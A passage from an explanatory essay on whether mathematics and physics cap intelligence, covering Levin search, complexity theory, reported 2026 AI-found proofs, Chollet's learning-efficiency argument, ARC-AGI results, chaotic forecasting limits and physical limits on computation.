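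Genewein and colleagues likewise consider brute-force approximations of AIXI more interesting in theory than in practice, and they point to more sophisticated approximations. One of these, by Joel Veness and colleagues (2011), learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man on an ordinary computer.

### Levin search

The mathematician Leonid Levin devised the blind search described earlier, which runs all programs side by side and gives the longer ones less time. On any problem whose answers a computer can check, Levin search is slower than the fastest program by at most a constant factor, apart from the time spent on checking. That factor is about 2 to the power of the fastest program's length in bits, however large the problem becomes.

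The factor is so large that the search is practical only if it builds on earlier solutions. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) describes a system that does this. The system learned a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 30 disks, the shortest solution takes more than a billion moves, but a short program can generate them all.

### How large a predictor has to be

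AIXItl and Levin search have very short programs. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a computable predictor can't be both small and fully general, even with unlimited time and data. He counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes on it.

For any predictor p, a program can repeatedly run p and print the binary digit that p does not predict, so p is wrong every time. This program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so it is only slightly longer than p. If p can learn to predict every sequence that programs of up to n bits produce, this program must have more than n bits, so p must have at least about n bits. Legg also showed that slightly more than n bits are enough.

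A machine has to store its own program, so the memory it needs grows at least in proportion to n, the complexity of the sequences it can learn. This is a small requirement, because each additional bit doubles the number of programs the predictor can handle. The theorem would allow a one-terabyte predictor to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to about eight trillion bits.

The sequences that force a predictor to be large are also practically impossible to compute. Legg described one small predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and copies the next digit from the first one that matches the digits so far. After 100 digits that takes about 6 × 10^60 steps, so the predictor saves memory but is far too slow to use. A sequence too hard to compute for this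 predictor to learn would take about 10^120 steps by the 400th digit, about as many operations as Lloyd estimates the universe has performed. Legg's theorem therefore puts hardly any limit on minds that deal only with the physical world.

The same argument gives a stronger result for time. Running a predictor p and reversing its answer takes barely longer than running p, so no predictor that uses t steps per digit can learn every sequence that takes slightly more than t steps per digit to produce. No mind, however well designed, can predict everything that a faster machine might do. Legg extended his results to agents that act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

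He also found that no consistent system of mathematics can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity once that complexity exceeds roughly 1,000 bits, although such predictors exist. Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

### Problems of any difficulty

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a similar trick to prove the time hierarchy theorem. For any reasonable time limit, there is a problem that no program can solve within the limit but some program can solve with slightly more time. One example is to decide whether a given program, when fed its own text, answers "no" within the limit. Another program can find out by running the given program for that long, which takes slightly more time than the limit. No program can always decide this correctly within the limit, because if one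 did and was fed its own text, the correct answer would be "yes" whenever it answered "no", and vice versa.

More compute therefore always makes it possible to solve new problems, and an ability scale that counted all of them would never level off. Most of these problems are artificial, but the theorem also has consequences for chess. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to work out who can force a win from any given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. The result concerns perfect play in the worst case, and chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly.

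In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. He constructed a problem for which, given any program that solves it, another program takes only about the logarithm of the first one's running time on all large enough inputs. If one program takes 2^1000 steps on a very large input, a second may take about 1,000, and a third about ten.

For the problems in Blum's speedup theorem, no formula can give the least time needed as a function of the problem's size. The requirement curve still makes sense if we define its levels by particular tasks. Step counts are whole numbers, so at least one of the programs that complete a given task takes the fewest steps. The theorem doesn't apply to searches for answers that are easy to check, because Levin search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program for them.

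### Does NP-hardness cap intelligence?

A more common argument that mathematics limits intelligence concerns problems whose answers are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 friendship lookups, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one.

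An algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose answers a fast algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, as most researchers believe, no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

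In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs the argument that most of what an intelligent agent has to do is NP-hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, gains only slightly more from solving them and has little effect on the world. Gwern quotes a version by the writer Ramez Naam. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a mind twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

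The table shows how the largest solvable problem grows if compute increases by 11 or 20 orders of magnitude, the ends of Forethought's range for hardware alone. In each row, the largest problem today's computers can solve has size 100.

| Time needed for size n | Largest size with 10^11 times the compute | Largest size with 10^20 times |
|---|---|---|
| n² | about 32 million | 10^12 |
| n^10 | about 1,260 | 10,000 |
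| 1.3^n | about 196 | about 275 |
| 2^n | about 136 | about 166 |

The bottom two rows seem to support the argument, but Gwern replies that real tasks rarely require the perfect answer to the worst possible case. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem) is NP-hard, but researchers have found the exact solution for 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest.

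Proving that no better answer exists can take far more work than finding a good one. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. By June, researchers knew that no tour could be more than 0.01 per cent shorter. Proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest took them until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

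Typical cases can also be much easier than the worst ones. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables and clauses, although the general problem is NP-hard. An agent can also change the problem. For example, barcodes on a warehouse floor let robots that navigate poorly work there.

Gwern also objects that Naam's calculation keeps resources fixed, when a powerful agent could acquire more computers and write faster code. Small advantages can also matter a great deal, because they compound and the winner of a contest may take everything. A company that grows 1 per cent faster each month than a competitor of the same initial size is 3.3 times as large after ten years.

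Human brains face the same mathematical limits as computers. Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, remarks that machines could overpower humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better imperfect methods than ours. NP-hardness therefore gives no reason to expect a limit on intelligence near the human level.

The argument works better for codes, because their designers make typical cases hard and a nearly correct key is worthless. If trying every key is the only way to break a code, adding 67 bits to the key offsets a 10^20-fold increase in compute. Even then, the secret may not be safe, because spies often steal keys or exploit faulty software. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems that would still need P to equal NP.

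### Where the conjectures stand

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. He thinks a solution needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far away, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

His optimism follows a series of proofs found by AI. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. It differs from the familiar determinant only in having no minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but the new proofs show that no method using only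 additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that an n × n table needs at least about

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is some positive constant

The best known method takes around 2^n operations. For a table with 1,024 rows, that is about 10^308 operations, while the lower limit is about three million if c is set to one for illustration. The true number needed could be anywhere in between.

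Lower limits for ordinary computing are weaker still. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports on an OpenAI paper of 24 November that deals with checking whether a list contains a duplicate. Since the early 1970s, researchers had been unable to prove that general circuits for problems like this need more than a fixed number of logic gates per item. The paper contains a proof that the number per item has to grow with the list, though only as a power of the logarithm of its length. It also settles how many steps are needed to multiply two n × n tables, the main operation in AI models. The minimum grows as n^2.25, and mathematicians rarely know the growth rate of such a minimum.

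Genewein and colleagues list OpenAI's October refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, and a similar one by Anthropic, only as candidates, but the hypothesis is now known to be false. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have also published an elementary proof, which takes 18 pages. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time for 3-SAT with n variables as about

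2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n)), where c is a constant

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n, so the running time is no longer strictly exponential. This makes no practical difference. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type gain nothing on formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, and the universe has only about 2^270 atoms.

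The refutation also covers only some NP-hard problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several that now have faster methods in theory, including finding a large group of people who are all strangers to each other. It also lists problems with no known faster method, mostly because the chosen items have to form a connected network. Fortnow writes that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps for n cities.

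Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose relying on a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. They show that the standard way of deriving lower limits would still work. But this hypothesis is also unproven, and a better algorithm could refute it too.

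### A smooth score and uneven abilities

Genewein and colleagues argue that, with ideal algorithms, the Legg–Hutter score rises smoothly as compute grows, because known approximations of AIXI improve with more running time. But they say it is hard to predict what a more intelligent system could do, because actual systems tend to be far better at some tasks than at others, and mastering one hard task barely changes the total score.

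Proofs about worst cases don't show how much compute a level of intelligence needs, because approximate methods often need far less than the worst case. Many tasks also depend on measurements, which have limited precision, and on experiments, some of which take as long as the process they study. For example, if nobody can simulate human ageing accurately enough, testing a treatment for it could take decades however much compute is available.

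## Whether intelligence levels off however much is spent

There may be a level of ability that no mind could exceed with any amount of compute, energy or time. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles for testing machine reasoning, defends a version of this view. In a 2026 post, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a nearly round ball can't get much rounder. He thinks people are already close to the bound. Towell quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

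### A best possible rate of learning

The argument starts from the definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. Suppose two people start with the same knowledge, and one learns a game in ten rounds while the other needs a thousand to play as well. By this definition, the faster learner is more intelligent.

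Efficiency of this kind can have a maximum. Suppose a player has to identify one of about a million equally likely objects by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the number of objects that remain, so even a perfect player needs about 20 questions, and a player who needs 22 can improve by only about two. For learning in general, Towell takes the maximum to be Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction.

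Chollet adds that machines' advantages in speed, working memory and recall are separate from intelligence, and that people can mostly get them from tools such as notebooks and databases. If he is right, a machine could be faster than us and remember more, but it couldn't learn much more than we do from the same evidence.

The maximum depends on what the learner assumes at the start. In the guessing game, someone who knows that the object is usually an animal needs fewer questions on average. Towell cites the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no method is best on all possible problems, and concludes that people are near the maximum only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. But the theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely, which weakens this argument because, as a commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* points out, that doesn't seem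 to be true in our universe.

People could still be specialised, though. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept* describes a paper in which LeCun, an AI researcher, and others argue that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised, and that we feel general only because we can't see our blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already answered similar arguments by calling brains "extremely general".

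Even a firm limit on the rate of learning would not limit ability. According to *The sample efficiency black hole*, a person hears and sees about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A machine that learned only as efficiently as a person, but from 100 trillion tokens, would have the experience of 500,000 people, though much of it would overlap. Other abilities need hardly any experience. The rules of chess are enough to work out the best move, so a player is limited by how much they can calculate. Chollet could reply that these are advantages of speed and memory, not of intelligence, but that distinction would not change a requirement curve whose levels are tasks.

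### How close people are to the maximum

By the same figures, people learn from at least 50,000 times fewer tokens than the leading models do. This shows that people are better learners than today's machines, but not that they are near the best possible. Nobody can directly measure how far people are from the best possible learner, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method.

Towell also cites the ARC puzzles as evidence for Chollet's view, because people score about 85 per cent on them and AI systems scored much lower. AI systems have since caught up, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and 90.4 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 4 December the best entry in the yearly ARC contest scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2,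 compared with 24.03 per cent for the winner a year earlier.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The models' scores have since risen quickly. The table's figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and the reports above.

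| Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | Official | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, which keeps the model's reasoning | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard, which lets the model keep notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Special setup ("Provider Adapter") | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Special setup ("Provider Adapter") | 100% |

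The score for each level of a game depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes 100 actions where that person took 10 scores 1 per cent. If GPT-6 Astra had been equally inefficient on every level, its 62.7 per cent would mean it took about 26 per cent more actions than the person. A system that took half as many actions as the person would score 100 per cent, the same as one that matched them, so the test can't show whether there is room above the human level, which is what Chollet's claim is about. In a 2025 post that Willison quotes, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so good human scores on it are weak evidence that people are near a maximum.

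These scores may also exaggerate how well AI models handle unfamiliar problems. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way.

### Whether a notebook can replace working memory

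GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores are relevant to Chollet's claim that memory is separate from intelligence. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the model scored almost five times as high, so a change in memory alone can greatly change a system's measured efficiency. The result also partly supports Chollet's claim, because the improvement came from the software around the model, much as a person might do better with a notebook.

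Towell objects that a notebook stores facts but doesn't let anyone consider more of them at once. People can hold about seven items in mind, so they may miss a pattern that involves hundreds of variables even if they have written every variable down. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of ten particular switches, out of 500, are up. If the switches are set at random, someone who studies seven at a time will find no connection with the lamp, however many examples they see.

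The notebook can replace working memory in this case, but only for someone who already suspects what kind of rule to look for, knows the right method and has a great deal of time. With a little over 500 written observations, that person can use algebra to find which ten switches matter in about 20 million one-digit steps. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, but a person doing one step per second would need about eight months without a break.

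Towell's real example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on thousands of interacting parts, and biologists with supercomputers failed for decades to predict it reliably before AlphaFold did. People built AlphaFold, so Chollet could count it as one of their tools. But if we count a tool as human intelligence even when it does the part of the work people can't, we can infer little about what machines can do from the claim that human intelligence is near its maximum.

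### Deutsch's universality claim

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a related conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that another mind could surpass people only in speed and memory, both of which we can increase with technology. He points out that some systems become universal once they cross a threshold. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits whose values depend on their position can write any whole number. A computer with a few basic operations can likewise run any program, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that people crossed such a threshold when they became able to create explanations, and that they can therefore in principle understand anything that can be explained.

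Turing and others proved that computers are universal. No similar proof exists for people's ability to explain things, because nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. A person could work through any program by hand, but might not understand what it does.

Universality also doesn't determine how much time or memory a computation needs. A home computer that does a thousand multiplications a second could run a modern language model if it had enough memory. If the model needed 200 billion multiplications for each token, the computer would take about six years to produce one. Speed and memory can therefore decide whether anyone ever solves a problem. A mind that worked exactly like a person's, but a thousand times as fast, would complete a 40-year career in about two weeks. Deutsch's claim could be true even if a machine outperformed every group of human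 experts.

Speed doesn't seem to explain all the differences between AI models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks that older ones did not reliably solve with any number of tokens tested. Deutsch could reply that current models haven't crossed his threshold yet, or that the older ones would have succeeded with more tokens.

### Limits in the world

The task can also set a ceiling. Nobody can do better than perfect play in a board game, or predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, allows for this in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), where he defines superintelligence partly as making predictions "where predictions are possible". In a conversation that Shapira discusses in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, the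 investor Martin Casado goes further and argues that the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe. Shapira, who disagrees, takes him to mean that superintelligence is impossible because even parts of the universe are too hard to simulate.

Weather shows how much such a limit can matter. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in our knowledge of its present state grow rapidly. If errors double every 1.5 days, a forecast with a starting error e stays useful until the error reaches some limit E, after

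1.5 × log2(E / e) days

Ten times better data therefore adds 1.5 × log2(10), or about five days.

| Improvement in the starting data | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 15 |
| 1 million times | 30 |
| 1 trillion times | 60 |

The resources needed rise even faster than the table suggests. Random errors in independent measurements partly cancel out, but cutting the error in their average tenfold takes a hundred times as many measurements. A civilisation that multiplied its measurements by 10^20 would gain only about 50 days.

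The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the limit is stricter, because small swirls of air change faster than large ones. An error about a small swirl soon spoils the forecast for swirls twice its size, then four times its size, and eventually for whole storm systems. In the kind of turbulence he assumed, each time the size halves, an error takes only about 0.63 times as long to spread to the next size up. Suppose that observing swirls half as large as before adds one day to the forecast. The next halving adds 0.63 days, the one after that 0.40, and so on. Even infinitely many halvings would add no more than 2.7 days in total. Lorenz estimated that nobody could forecast even the largest weather patterns more than a few weeks ahead.

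The argument depends on how much energy the small swirls carry. If they carried much less, they would change no faster than the large ones, every halving would add the same amount of time, and there would be no finite limit. Measurements show that swirls a thousand kilometres or more across follow this pattern, but those below a few hundred kilometres follow Lorenz's, so his limit probably holds.

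In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, DeepMind's learned weather model, to test the two-week limit that forecasters usually assume on weather forecasts. They adjusted the starting data for forecasts throughout 2020 until GraphCast's results matched the real weather as closely as possible. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. But the adjustments required knowing how the weather had turned out, so no forecaster could have made them at the time. The same starting data reduced the errors of another learned model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent. Much of the gain therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's own flaws.

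The test also can't refute Lorenz, because learned models may lack the effect he described. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors grow quickly at first in models based on physics, but not in Pangu-Weather. In a model like that, forecasts would appear to have no limit even if the real atmosphere has one.

Limits on prediction restrict action less than they restrict forecasting. Nobody can predict which way an unsupported broom will fall, but many people can balance one on a hand by correcting its movements as they happen. A machine that couldn't forecast next month's weather could still design buildings that withstand any likely storm.

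### What the proofs of late 2026 show

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that no intelligent entity had ever designed anything smarter than itself. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls this circular because it treats something never having happened as proof that it can't. It adds that Claude already exceeds each of its designers in many fields, though a whole team built it.

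Recent mathematics is better evidence against a ceiling at the human level. Understanding AI reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had tried since 1859 to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. GeekRadar reported that on 4 December OpenAI published papers in which one of its internal models disproved another famous problem, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model found shapes that match a four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

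These results rule out a ceiling at the level mathematicians had reached on those problems, but not one slightly higher, because a single success above the human level doesn't show how much further ability can rise. The Riemann proof was also a joint effort. Alpöge guided the approach, though he told the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proofs also don't show whether the machines had better ideas than people or just tried far more of them. Chollet and Deutsch could both attribute the results to speed and memory. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need 16 years to read it. A version of about 76,000 lines, which appeared five days later, would take less than a month. The shorter version fits Deutsch's view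 that people can understand whatever a machine discovers, but reading a proof is much easier than finding one.

Mathematics also avoids the two kinds of limit discussed above. A proof requires no new measurements, so the results are little evidence of how efficiently a machine learns from experience, and nothing in a proof is random or chaotic. A computer can also check each attempt. Genewein and colleagues list other recent AI achievements, including finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, but a machine can test many of its own attempts at software too. Success in these fields is weaker evidence about tasks where each trial takes months, such as testing a drug on patients.

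Unsolved problems don't show that intelligence has a ceiling either. Yam News reported that the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still open in late November, but the Riemann hypothesis had also been open until that month.

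## How much computation physics allows

Even a task with no inherent limit on performance needs computation, and physics limits how much computation anyone can do. The most important limit in practice comes from the heat a computer gives off. Physics also limits how fast a single step can be, how much information fits into a given space, and how large a machine can be if its parts have to work together quickly.

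### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found the least heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why there has to be a minimum. Two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state, so the information in an erased bit must go somewhere. If it goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it makes them more disordered, which means releasing heat of at least

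E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. At 300 kelvins, or 27 degrees Celsius, E is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Cooling the computer lowers E, but the refrigerator uses energy to move the heat into a warm room. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total would be back at the room-temperature figure. In TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (2026), physicists in Jerusalem estimate that a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor could store a bit, and that erasing the bit would take about five times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvins. With a perfect refrigerator, the total would be about five times the limit at room temperature. The estimate comes partly from simulations, and one of the paper's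 three reviewers opposed its publication.

To turn erasures into FLOP, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. Forethought assumes ten for 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two numbers and returns one, so it erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. The limit is then about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases between N and N × log N bits. For 8-bit numbers that is 8 to 24 bits, so the limit could be about half as high. Ordinary circuits erase many more bits because they discard intermediate results at almost every step.

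Forethought puts today's chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule. NVIDIA's June 2026 specifications for its Rubin chip support this figure for 8-bit numbers. The table divides the chip's peak speed by 1,800 watts, the power NVIDIA assumes in its own comparisons, and scales the number of erasures with bit length.

| Length of the numbers | Rubin, FLOP per joule | Landauer limit, FLOP per joule | Gap |
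|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.9 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^19 | 3.6 million |
| 8 bits | 9.7 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 3.6 million |
| 16 bits | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 7.8 million |

The gap is about 6.5 orders of magnitude for the two shorter formats and nearly seven for the longest. The older H100 chip performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Much of the apparent progress since then therefore comes from using shorter numbers. These figures all assume peak speed, which real jobs seldom reach.

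### The nearer limit of today's chips

Nearly all current chips use a design called CMOS, in which transistors switch as electric charge flows in and out. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. The two main costs are switching the transistors and charging the wires between them. The energy that the wires need for one operation is

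C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance of each metre of wire (how much charge it takes up for each volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. The researchers chose a plausible range for each quantity, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts and 30 to 3,000 wires, and drew many random combinations. They did the same for the transistors.

The middle estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, and it could easily be five times too high or too low. Converted to 16-bit numbers, it is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. It is 120 to 240 times Rubin's efficiency, depending on how many bits each number has. Efficiency has improved by about 40 per cent a year, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

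Chips of this kind use far more energy than the Landauer limit partly because a bit that takes so little energy to change would flip at random. Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Moving data also takes more energy than calculating with it. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from a chip's main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. Their estimate leaves out chips that calculate inside the memory, send signals as light or recover the energy they use, so such designs might go beyond it.

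### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this by taking three bits and returning three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so no information is lost. A computer can do any calculation with Toffoli gates.

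A reversible computer still fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy it had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that the computer can avoid this by finishing the calculation, copying the answer and then running every step in reverse, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares this to a hiker retracing their steps. The copy needs blank memory, which takes energy to prepare, and Lloyd adds that correcting an error means erasing at least one bit. A machine that made one error per million operations could correct its errors with as little as one erasure per million operations, and in theory the energy per operation has no minimum.

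Today's chips waste energy mainly by throwing away the charge that represents each bit, which takes at least 30,000 times more energy than the Landauer limit. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that a circuit can recover this charge by guiding it back to the power supply, but only if the circuit also reverses the calculation. Reversal needs extra wiring, so the RENESIS tool for designing such chips weighs the energy recovered against that wiring.

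The voltage also has to change gradually, which slows the chip down. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that a chip running at half speed needs a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the same work as one fast chip for half the energy. If this continued, a thousandfold saving would take a thousand times as many chips, each running at a thousandth of the speed. But transistors leak a little current all the time, so at some point slowing them further no longer saves energy. Using many slow chips suits large jobs that split into many parts, but not long chains of steps that each depend on the last.

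Reversible hardware is still far from these savings. The US government's scientific advisers recommended the approach in 1984, and since then about a dozen research programmes have made test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). In August 2025 Vaire tested a reversible chip called Ice River, which used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's Michael Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy.

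A saving of 30 per cent is about a sixth of an order of magnitude. Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that the first chip's logic was deliberately simple and that the second is meant to compete with ordinary chips on speed, power and size. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, thinks Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but he and other outside experts expect it to take a long time to get there. In April 2026 Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described the company's chips as proof of concept. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

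### Limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of a computer even if it loses no energy. To perform an operation, a system has to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin published a proof that this takes at least h/(4E) seconds, so

operations per second ≤ 4E / h

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds.

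*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short version of the proof. A quantum state is a combination of waves, and each wave oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is a weighted sum of cosines and sines of angles x, where x is 2π × (wave energy) × t / h. The states are fully distinguishable only when the cosine sum and the sine sum are both zero. For any x that isn't negative,

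cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Averaging both sides over all the waves and setting both sums to zero gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t can't be less than h/(4E).

The E in this formula is the energy the machine contains, which it doesn't have to use up. One joule allows up to 6 × 10^33 operations a second for as long as the machine keeps it. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all the systems that run exactly at the limit, which form a very restricted class. Some quantum computers already flip single bits at the limit, but with very little energy.

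Memory has a similar limit, which Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981:

bits ≤ 2π × E × R / (ħ × c × ln 2)

Here E is the system's total energy, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it, c is the speed of light and ħ is h divided by 2π. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 10^42 bits.

Lloyd applied these ideas to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. If all its mass became energy available for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Its memory would hold only about 2 × 10^31 bits, far below Bekenstein's bound, because ordinary particles and light at that density can't store more. Only a black hole reaches the bound. A one-kilogram black hole would hold about 4 × 10^16 bits and evaporate in around 10^−19 seconds. Nobody knows whether it could do useful calculations.

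The laptop would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the sun gives off. Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit. Without exploding, it could do about 10^40 operations a second, roughly fifty billion times fewer than the laptop.

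### How large a fast mind can be

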